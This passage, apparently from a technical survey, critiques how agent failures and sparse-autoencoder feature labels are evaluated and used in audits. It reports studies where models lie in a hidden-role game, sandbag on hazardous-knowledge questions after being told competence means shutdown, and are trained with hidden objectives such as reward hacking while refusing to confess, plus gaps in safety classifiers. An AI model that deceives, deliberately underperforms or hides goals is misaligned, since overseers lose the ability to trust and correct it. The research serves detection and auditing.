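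Merging categories can raise kappa by removing a useful distinction. Suppose that half of 100 failures are planning errors, a quarter are checks of the wrong task, and a quarter are checks that accept an invented fact. Two judges always recognise the planning errors but guess between the two kinds of bad check. They agree on 75 failures and would agree on 37.5 by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375), or 0.60. Merging the two kinds into "bad check" raises kappa to 1. The taxonomy now passes the agreement test, but an engineer can no longer use it to tell which kind of check to fix.

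The AdaMAST paper states that the test shows consistent use, not correctness. To check correctness, it uses TRAIL, a set of 117 agent runs in which four software engineers had marked the errors. A panel of four models using AdaMAST's categories reached a kappa of 0.68 with the engineers on broad areas of failure. The same panel reached 0.52 with TRAIL's own 20 hand-written categories. Replacing the panel with four copies of one model lowered the kappa for AdaMAST's categories to 0.63.

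This is good evidence that people recognise the same broad areas, but weaker evidence about the specific categories within them. The check also covered only the taxonomy made for TRAIL. For any other system, people could describe errors in new runs before seeing the taxonomy, as in the study of failed debates. That could reveal failures all four models overlook and distinctions the editing has removed.

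### Comparing failed and successful runs

A contrast set is a sample of successful runs that researchers search for the same errors they found in failed runs. Pitre and colleagues compared failed debates with a contrast set of 500 successful ones. A model examined these debates without knowing the outcome and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Premature consensus, in which agents agree before checking the answer, appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones.

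However, the prompts for failed debates asked the model why the run had failed and gave "premature consensus" and "failed recovery" as example tags, while the prompt for successful debates was neutral. Communication errors appeared more common in successful debates (35%) than in failed ones (18%). The researchers attribute this to the prompts, so they interpret only large gaps.

Another part of the same study suggests that even a large gap may be unreliable. To train an early-warning system, the researchers collected 152 pairs of debates on the same question, where only one debate in each pair reached the right answer. A model labelled all the debates under the same instructions, with the outcomes hidden. It applied the "premature consensus" label to 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. This comparison used a stricter definition and a different model,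 so it doesn't overturn the earlier one. But much of the gap between 71% and 20% could come from the prompts or from harder questions.

A definition can also create the gap by itself. The taxonomy's "failed recovery after disagreement" means that agents notice a disagreement but don't turn it into a correct final answer. A debate that ends with the correct answer can hardly meet this definition, so the category would separate failures from successes however the agents handled the disagreement. For the paired debates, the researchers dropped the condition about the correct answer, and this failure also became about equally common in both groups.

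Giving a judge a list of failures may encourage it to find them. In one AdaMAST experiment, a model predicted whether runs had succeeded. Its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when it had to check each run against every category, because it predicted failure too often. The categories do carry some information about outcomes. On 17 tasks where agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed, passing runs had a median of three categories and failing runs had a median of four. Choosing the run with the fewest categories would pick a success 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a random choice.

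### Symptoms and causes

Judges can agree on what went wrong in a run without knowing what caused it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure, and assign MAST modes to the same runs. Claude assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The earliest error was a wrong decision in 16 of these, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handoff between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and defective instructions in 2.

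Even if all 44 labels are accurate, the failures need different remedies. Requiring a source for every stored fact might catch invented facts but would not reveal that the agents were working on the wrong task. Each of the nine other common modes also had several origins. Nobody has measured how well people agree with Claude's choice of origins, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

A text search of 58 runs from Who&When, a public collection, produced firmer evidence. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had labeled each failure with the agent responsible, and in 21 of the 25 runs they chose an agent other than the orchestrator. Some of these runs may have failed anyway because of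 an earlier mistake by that agent. But the labels have no option for a crash caused by the provider, so even perfect agreement between annotators would not have revealed these crashes.

Changing the system and rerunning it gives better evidence about causes. When Pitre and colleagues gave agents access to retrieved documents, the failure rate on the same questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Failed debates with premature consensus also became rarer. Many of those debates therefore probably failed at least partly because the agents lacked information, a cause that isn't apparent from the name "premature consensus".

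Checking a diagnosis against the repair takes less work. If the diagnosis is correct, it should predict where engineers fix the problem. Li and colleagues inspected 50 GitHub failures that occurred while agents were carrying out actions, and found a visible fix for 17. The fix was outside the agent for all ten failures attributed to outside systems, and in the agent for four of the seven attributed to the agent. However, the records used for labelling sometimes included the fix, so the annotators may already have known where it was made. A fairer test would hide the fix until they had chosen a source for the failure.

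## Documented cases of misleading feature labels

Researchers have tested a few labels about deception, reasoning and deliberate underperformance on models that were behaving in those ways. The labels often did not accurately describe what activated the features or what the features did.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, built a game that rewards lying and checked whether features labelled as deception fired when models lied. They adapted the game from Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. The model receives a scripted transcript of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the secret leader of the smaller side. That side wins at once if the players elect its leader president. Two players ask the model directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, so the model can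 lie for a chance to win a game it would probably lose by telling the truth.

All 38 models lied at least once. All six models that played a version about snails and slugs, which removes the politics, also lied at least once.

The researchers examined Gemma 2's activations with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with machine-written labels. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then checked whether those features fired during lies in the game. They also used examples from an earlier study in which a model acting as a stockbroker conceals insider trading. Four features did not fire in most of the examples: those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

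Some of the four inactive features may still have accurate labels. For example, a feature for misinformation in the news should be inactive here because the game contains no news. The fifth feature's activity doesn't show that it detects lies, because the game's rules involve secret roles and hidden loyalties. It might activate just as strongly when a player tells the truth.

The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in the snail game. Using Goodfire's SAE, they steered over 100 features with labels about deception, identity, concealment and similar subjects, at settings from −1 (minimum) to +1 (maximum). The model still falsely claimed to be a snail when they set the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme. However, steering the feature labeled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop it from mentioning bananas.

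There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not, so at least one feature with a label about deception can affect lying.

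DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no computing budget, ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They also give no activation rates for the four silent features.

The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the model may be lying just to follow the rules of a game. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that this kind of ambiguity seriously hinders testing any deception detector, because researchers have no examples of strategic deception that they can be reasonably confident are genuine. A feature that tracks real attempts to deceive might not activate in a game where everyone expects lies.

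### Four possible explanations

The silent features and the failed steering come from different models and different SAEs, so they may have different causes. There are four main candidates:

- **Wrong label:** the feature has little to do with deception.
- **Topic:** the feature responds to text about deception, but not to the act of deceiving.
- **Missing feature:** the SAE has no single feature for the act.
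- **Weak steering:** the feature does affect lying, but the intervention was too weak to show it. This could explain only the results in Llama.

A different test can help to separate each pair, except that one search serves for two of them:

| Explanations | Test | Result favouring the first | Result favouring the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or topic | Run the feature on new passages about deception and on similar passages about other things | It does not tell them apart | It fires mainly on the passages about deception |
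| Wrong label or missing feature | Ignore the labels and search all features for one that separates lies from honest answers in new games | One does, under an unrelated label | None does |
| Wrong label or weak steering | Increase the steering gradually, and do the same with unrelated features | Lying changes no more than with unrelated features | Lying changes more, while the text is still coherent |
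| Topic or missing feature | Search all features, as above | A feature for the act exists, but the labelled ones track the topic | None separates lies from honest answers |
| Topic or weak steering | Compare the feature's activation in lies and in honest answers to the same question | No difference | Higher activation in lies |
| Missing feature or weak steering | Steer with the average difference between the model's raw activations in lies and in honest answers | This stops the lying, but no single feature does at any strength | A labelled feature also stops it at a higher strength |

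Topic and missing feature can both be true, since an SAE may have features for text about deception and none for the act.

Some evidence counts against the possibility that DeLeeuw and colleagues steered too weakly. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes steering the same Llama model with several features related to deception and role-play, one of which had the same "tactical deception" label. Steering them together at settings of only 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction changed how often the model claimed to be conscious. Steering these features also affected its factual accuracy. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly steered with single features, which may have less effect, but steering with one of them at +1 made the text incoherent.

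For a simpler case, steering Llama to talk like a pirate, Goodfire has published a plot of steering strength against a model's rating of whether the answer is coherent and in the right style. A similar plot for lying would show whether any steering strength changes the model's honesty while leaving the text coherent.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) makes it less likely that SAEs lose the relevant information. It compared deception detectors that use the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors that use SAE features from one layer. The SAE versions did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. Together, the SAE features therefore keep most of the information these detectors need, although it may be spread over many features.

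In *Among Us* (2025), a study of another hidden-role game, two individual SAE features detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

Labellers mostly see evidence about the topic of a text rather than the model's behaviour. They usually read excerpts from web pages and other text that people wrote, so any lie in an excerpt comes from the writer, not the model.

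Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-4o mini labelled "references to dishonesty and deception in various contexts". The label covers only text that refers to deception, but a reader who shortens it to "the deception feature" may expect the feature to activate when Llama lies.

A good lie rarely refers to deception. In the snail game the lie is "I am a Snail", and the same words are true when a snail says them. A feature for lying must therefore depend on both the player's role and the answer. Researchers could test this with all four combinations:

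| Assigned role | "I am a Snail" | "I am a Slug" |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | True | Lie |
| Slug | Lie | True |

A feature that activates across a row tracks the role, and one that activates down a column tracks the words. Only a feature that activates in both "Lie" cells and no others might represent lying. Researchers can write the answers for a first test, but then need to repeat it with lies that the model chose to tell.

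This design also deals with a problem in simpler comparisons. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports features that were almost always active under truthful instructions and mostly inactive under deceptive ones, or the reverse. Both the instructions and the model's behaviour differ between the two conditions, so these features could be tracking either.

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a second experiment with a similar weakness. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and found that its SAE activations, taken together without labels, separated runs in which it made the trade from runs in which it refused. They suggest that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. However, the features that best separated the runs had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data".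 Runs in which the model places an order probably contain more text of this kind, so the features may separate the runs by their content.

### Features that seem to represent reasoning

A feature labelled "reasoning" may respond only to cues such as the words "wait" and "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests how often this happens. The "reasoning" label in the paper comes from a common method of selecting features, not from a labeller, but a labeller given the same texts could make the same mistake.

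The researchers first looked for features that were more active on reasoning text than on ordinary web text. They measured the gap with Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on reasoning text − mean activation on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

They took up to 100 features with the largest d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature, often just three tokens, into 64-token passages of ordinary text. If this raised the feature's activation by a d of at least 0.2, they counted the feature as at least weakly driven by cues. They counted a d of 0.8 or more as a large effect.

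| Model | Features with at least a small effect | Features with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 43–56% | 1–8% |

The share of features that shallow cues explain depends heavily on the threshold. At a d of 0.2, a feature's activations with and without the inserted words still overlap a lot, so calling it a mere word detector would be too strong. In Gemma 2, very few features showed a large effect.

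The next test covered features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a hypothesis about what activated each feature, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, which counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's highest value on the original reasoning text. The second was paraphrased reasoning meant not to activate the feature, which counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that value.

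Gemini classified all 248 features in the main experiments, and all 117 it examined in the other three models, as not tracking reasoning. For example, one feature had fired on step-by-step answers to arithmetic problems. Gemini labelled it as responding to language about handling things "separately" or "individually", and activated it with a passage about packing fragile china.

This result is less decisive than it sounds, because Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement. Some people would also call planning how to pack china a kind of reasoning. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature, with five attempts at each kind of counterexample in every round, which might be enough to turn up exceptions to a good label. Running the same procedure on features whose meaning is known would show how often it rejects a correct label.

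The study also gives a mathematical reason why SAEs may favour cues. Suppose a cue such as "wait" always adds 1 to the model's activations along one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text, and its contribution has the same total squared size but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. The SAE's sparsity penalty, which keeps few features active, moves each weight 0.2 closer to zero and sets any weight smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue's weight falls to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared size. Most of the other weights become zero, leaving only about 1% of their total squared size.

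This simplified model leaves out how SAEs learn their directions. The researchers also accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both cues and reasoning.

Finally, they steered Gemma 3 12B with the three highest-ranked features from one layer, adding each feature at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

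| Steering | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract describes these changes as "minimal". A score of 13.6% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer. None of the features improved accuracy, so the experiment provides no evidence that they help the model reason. The falls also do not show that the model relies on these features for reasoning, because the researchers did not steer with unrelated features for comparison.

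### A label that sounded like sandbagging

Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has a feature labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". The label appears to describe sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering with the feature would make a sandbagging model reveal what it knew. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a post about the same experiment, gives more of the results.

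The researchers gave Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. They told it that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with each of 15 features, at four settings, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

recovery = (accuracy with steering − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

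For comparison, they also tried adding a note to the prompt saying that the model was in real use and not being evaluated.

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems", turned down | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…", turned down | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions", turned up | 21.8% | 25.0% |
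| Note saying that the model is in real use | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The second row shows that turning down the sandbagging feature reduced sandbagging, as expected if the label is right. But a feature about probability puzzles reduced it slightly more, and one about emoticons reduced it nearly as much, so this result alone doesn't confirm the label.

All three features brought accuracy to about 25%, the rate expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Any intervention that made Llama ignore its instructions and guess would therefore produce a recovery of about 22%. With 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a guessing model's accuracy by 3 percentage points, so none of the three results is clearly better than guessing.

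Nguyen and colleagues found that steering with features related to deception and testing was slightly more effective than steering with unrelated ones, but they called the results ambiguous and suggested that steering may only have added noise. Steering with random directions of the same size would help show whether it did.

The label's wording makes the feature seem better understood than it is. The words "intentional" and "strategic" imply motives, which a few excerpts rarely establish. A labeller can write such a phrase as easily as "plural nouns", and the extra detail does not mean anyone has checked it.

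A signal can also detect the situation that leads to a behaviour without detecting the behaviour itself. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports preliminary results for a direction in the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. The direction, which did not come from an SAE, detected prompts presented as evaluations with an AUROC of about 0.81. But steering with it did not change how much the model sandbagged, and it was no better than chance at predicting which questions the model would sandbag.

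### How common misleading labels are

These cases cannot show how common misleading labels are, because the researchers did not choose the features at random. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for words about deception, Nguyen and colleagues picked one feature because its label was striking, and the reasoning study selected the features that best separated two kinds of text. Four of the five Gemma features were silent, but this 80% is not an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Even with a random sample of five, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

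Researchers may be more likely to write up surprising failures than labels that work, which would make misleading labels look more common than they are. But few researchers test a behaviour label on the behaviour itself, so many misleading labels could remain unnoticed. The share of deception labels that are misleading would not apply to a whole dictionary of features, since labels about words and grammar are probably easier to get right.

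A proper estimate of the error rate would need a random sample of labels that mention a behaviour, and examples in which the model does and does not show it. Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether a label such as "deception and betrayal" counts as correct if it describes the text that activates the feature, or only if the feature also distinguishes the model's lies from its honest statements, because the error rate depends on that choice.

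## Rewriting or withholding labels that fail

Researchers can sometimes fix a label that fails a test. The labeller may have seen unrepresentative examples, or no counterexamples, and may do better with fuller evidence. But some features have no short, accurate description, so another attempt will only produce a different wrong label.

### Choosing the labeller's examples

The simplest way to fix a failed label is to show the labeller different examples. Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of examples can make a label too narrow or too broad.

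Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a collection of text. The strongest 100 firings are all on "tax refund", and the other 900 are on phrases such as "repaid the loan" and "money-back guarantee". A labeller that sees 40 of the strongest examples will probably write "tax refunds", which has a recall of 10%.

If the labeller is instead given four examples from each tenth of the range, its label has to cover all of them, so it might write "money and transactions". That label covers all 1,000 firings, but if it also fits 49,000 passages that don't activate the feature, its precision is 2%. The best label, "giving money back", is between the two in breadth. But activating examples alone cannot show that "money and transactions" is too broad, because it fits every activating example that "giving money back" fits.

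Paulo and colleagues also found that labels written from a wider sample sometimes fit the strongest activations less well. This can outweigh the benefit of wider coverage, because a feature contributes more to the model's internal state when it activates more strongly. A label written from the strongest activations is still useful if readers know it covers only those.

Better sampling doesn't help if the excerpts are too short. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token excerpts to work poorly for features that depend on longer passages. Longer excerpts would mean showing the labeller fewer examples or paying for a more capable model.

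### Revising a label with counterexamples

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* rules out overly broad labels by testing them on hard negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. In the refund example, "She repaid the loan" activates the feature and "She took out the loan" does not. The label "money and transactions" fails because it fits both sentences, while "giving money back" passes because it fits only the first.

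The method then revises the label repeatedly, producing a branching tree of versions. It also builds each label from components, which can describe a feature with several meanings better than a single phrase. The researchers report that both changes improve the labels and that testing on similar sentences exposes biases in existing methods.

The right counterexamples depend on what the label describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a grammatical feature should still respond when the words change but the grammar does not. That test doesn't apply to a feature for a particular word.

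Repeated revision can also inflate scores. Suppose a labeller writes ten versions of a label, each correct for about 75% of texts in the long run. If a researcher scores each version on a different set of 20 texts and keeps the highest-scoring one, that version will score about 89% on average, although it is no better than the others. The final label therefore needs to be tested on new texts, including new hard negatives.

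### Training a labeller on activations

A labeller can also learn from its failures. *SAEExplainer* describes one that does not read example texts. The researchers add the feature's direction to the labeller's own internal state and ask what it represents. The labeller first learns to imitate labels from Neuronpedia. It then goes through two rounds of further training:

1. The labeller writes six candidate labels for each feature.
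2. Another model writes four short texts based on each candidate.
3. The researchers run the texts through the model that the feature comes from. Each candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
4. Training teaches the labeller to prefer the best candidate to a plausible one that scored lower, usually by at least 15%.

This reward is lenient because only the best of the four texts counts. If each text has a 25% chance of activating the feature strongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The reward also does not measure recall, so a label that describes only one strong trigger can score as well as one that covers every activation.

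One of the resulting labels begins "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'". A text with three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, although Neuronpedia's highest recorded activation was 2.97. The label is clearly useful for writing text that activates the feature, but this doesn't show that film titles account for most of the feature's activations.

An experiment that increased the number of candidates from two to ten suggests the same problem. With more candidates, the labels became better at producing texts that activate the feature but worse at describing the feature's effect on output. The researchers suggest that selecting for high activations narrows a label's meaning.

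The table compares the trained labeller's labels with those that larger models wrote from examples. The first two columns cover 300 features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column comes from the study in which people chose between an activating text and a similar one.

| Labeller | Texts written from the label that activate the feature | Steering effects that a judge matches to the label | Texts that people choose correctly |
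|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default, GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 69.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 70.0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 71.7% | 81% |
| *SAEExplainer* | 58.4% | 76.0% | 87% |

The first column is the weakest evidence of improvement because it uses the same kind of score as the training reward. The researchers used different prompts for training and evaluation, and measured the share of ten texts that activated the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum. But a labeller that had only learned to name strong triggers would still do well.

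The other columns are more independent. People did much better with labels from the trained labeller than with the default ones, but its lead over Claude is only three features out of 50, which could easily be chance.

### Similar labels on distant features

The researchers also tested 2,000 features from the same layer for label collision. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them ranked in the top 10% of all pairs for label similarity. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for the trained labeller's.

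If label similarity were unrelated to direction similarity, the share would be about 10%, so the default labels did worse than chance on this measure. For example, they described one feature as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and a distant one as "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained labeller described the first in terms of HTML and CSS and the second in terms of code for filling and migrating databases.

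Such labels are similar rather than identical, so the figures are not comparable with McCann's 82.1%, which counts only exact matches. The measure is also relative, so a labeller that wrote equally vague labels for every feature could still score about 10%. The researchers therefore also report the average similarity of labels for distant features, which was 0.475 for the default labels and 0.383 for the trained labeller's.

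### Training a labeller on existing labels

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also train a labeller to read a feature's direction. They train it to reproduce Neuronpedia labels that another model has judged specific and well supported by their examples, rather than rewarding it for activating the feature. The main test is whether its labels for new features agree with Neuronpedia's.

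Labels from the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with 52.3% of the reference labels in the main test set and 56.1% in a set with stricter quality standards. Agreement reached 80.5% for features that the SAE's design prioritizes. Without the training, the same model's labels agreed with at most 2.5% in any set. The trained labeller saves a lot of computation because it can describe new features without a large collection of text being run through the model.

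Meng and colleagues note that agreement does not show that a label is correct. The labeller gets credit for copying a mistake and can lose credit for correcting one. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activates it most is consistently "forever". The trained labeller wrote "forever", which fits better.

The test sets also leave out features whose Neuronpedia labels failed the quality filter. These features most need new labels, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would repair bad labels.

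### Labellers that run experiments

An agent can test its labels while it writes them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a feature's ten strongest examples and has GPT-5 propose four labels. For each label, the agent writes a text that should activate the feature, then measures the activation. It can then accept, reject or refine the label, or keep it and try another text. The agent stops when it has accepted or rejected every label or reached the round limit.

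A standard labeller had described one feature as detecting English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". It also found that a feature for locks in computer code did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door".

Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 for both. Averaged over the 12 layers, the share of texts that activated the feature when written from its label was 0.59 for the agent and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. Accuracy at predicting activations on held-out text showed a smaller gain, from 0.64 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.71 with the agent.

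The method again gains more on the kind of test it uses to choose its labels. This kind of test favours narrow labels. If the feature had also fired on "shan't", an agent testing the label "can't" might never have tried that word. To find such omissions, the agent also needs activating texts it did not see when it wrote the label.

### Comparing an agent with published explanations

Researchers could instead check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with the components of circuits, which are groups of model parts that carry out a task together. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to those in published studies of six tasks.

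The agent often agreed with the experts, but overall it did no better than Claude reading a fixed set of results and writing its answer in one pass. The agent also tested its ideas on new prompts, but the comparison did not count this in its favor.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Experts had called one component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

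An agent can also agree with the experts without learning anything from its experiments. When asked directly, Claude could list the components of one well-known circuit and their functions from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. For another task, it guessed an explanation close to the published one.

To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the results for the circuit it had memorised. Accuracy hardly changed until scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Its steady accuracy below that level could be due to memory or to an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

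Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test measures the change for every pair of heads, then checks whether heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. A correct group would get the same score with a false label, so the label still needs a separate test.

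### Deciding what to publish

The test results can guide what to publish about a feature or cluster:

| Test result | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The label predicts new members and survives hard negatives | The label and its score |
| The label works on ordinary text but has known exceptions | The label, its score and the exceptions |
| Two or more separate patterns each pass | A label for each pattern, with the share of members it covers |
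| The evidence supports only part of the label | That part alone |
| No label works better than one taken from another category | An index number and examples, without a name |

Several specific labels are better than one vague label when a category has several meanings. Suppose 60% of a feature's activations are on Java error messages and the other 40% are on legal objections. "Formal complaints" might loosely cover both, but it would also fit much text that does not activate the feature. Adding a label can never reduce recall, so a long enough list will cover every example the labeller has seen. Each label should therefore identify members in new text that the other labels miss, without adding many false ones.

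Exceptions in a label can reflect how the feature works rather than a labelling mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader feature's role. For example, a feature for plural nouns might not fire on "children" because another feature for that word already carries the information. "Plural nouns, except 'children'" would then be more accurate than any simpler label.

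The score needed for publication depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct label saves readers an amount of work *b* and a false one costs them *h*, publishing is worthwhile when the probability that the label is correct exceeds

h / (b + h).

If a false label does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, a label should be published only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. It makes sense to set a higher threshold for "deception" than for "plural nouns", because readers are more likely to act on a "deception" label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that researchers need to try to falsify claims that a single feature represents a high-level behaviour.

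People who search a dictionary by keyword will not find a feature whose label has been withheld, but they can search the text of its strongest and weakest examples if those are published. The entry should also distinguish a feature that nobody has tested from one whose labels all failed, and include the rejected labels with the counterexamples that ruled them out. A later labeller with longer excerpts may then find a description that works without repeating the same mistakes.

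## Using labels in audits and monitoring

An auditor can use labels to decide where to look, to count how often a behaviour occurs, or to conclude that it does not occur. Labels that only direct attention have to be right often enough to justify the time spent following them up, because someone will read the underlying material before acting. To correct a count, the auditor needs to know the labels' error rates. To conclude that a behaviour is absent, the auditor needs evidence that the search would have found it if it had been there.

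False alarms are also easier to see than missed abuse. If a safety team reviews 20 clusters with suspicious names and finds abuse in five, it can count the hours it spent on the other 15, but not the abusive clusters with harmless-sounding names, because nobody opened them. A team that judges its labels by wasted hours may therefore tighten its criteria and save time while missing more abuse. Reviewing a random sample of the clusters with harmless-sounding names would reveal some of the misses.

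### Leads from conversation logs

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Anthropic used Clio's clusters to find abuse involving several accounts. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In the third case, accounts were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases.

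This could work without the cluster's name mentioning abuse. In the keyword case, an accurate name would describe an ordinary marketing task. The number of accounts making the same request was suspicious, and the evidence of coordination came from the accounts themselves. Clio's grouping by meaning still helped, because several of these schemes used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

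A small number of authorised staff reviewed each suspicious cluster, and Anthropic takes no automated enforcement action based on clusters alone. This protects users placed in the wrong cluster. Reviewers judged about 3% of a typical cluster's members doubtful, so banning everyone in a cluster of 1,000 users could punish about 30 people for a grouping mistake.

Anthropic also used Clio when it did not know what to expect, such as after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. Before the US elections that year, Claude picked out conversations about US politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and staff looked through the clusters for new kinds of harm. Some clusters led to further Clio runs or a limited manual review. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its rules prohibit. Any conversation that Claude missed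 could not appear in a cluster, however good the labels were.

Clusters can also provide leads about other monitoring tools. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two had a correlation of 0.71. Clusters where they differed pointed to possible mistakes by the classifiers:

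- The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.
- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.
- They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

The comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct. If Claude and the classifiers both overlooked a kind of harm, a cluster containing it would score low on both measures and would not stand out.

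### Leads from feature labels

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, where the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking (getting a high reward by unintended means). That result does not show how much feature labels contributed, because Marks and colleagues also had other techniques. One of these makes the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned not to say as the assistant. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

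Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools one at a time. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

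The SAE tool listed the most active features while the model answered 50 generic questions. It kept only the positions in the text where a language model judged that the features shared a theme. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it. Feature labels related to AI governance and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers provided the evidence of bias.

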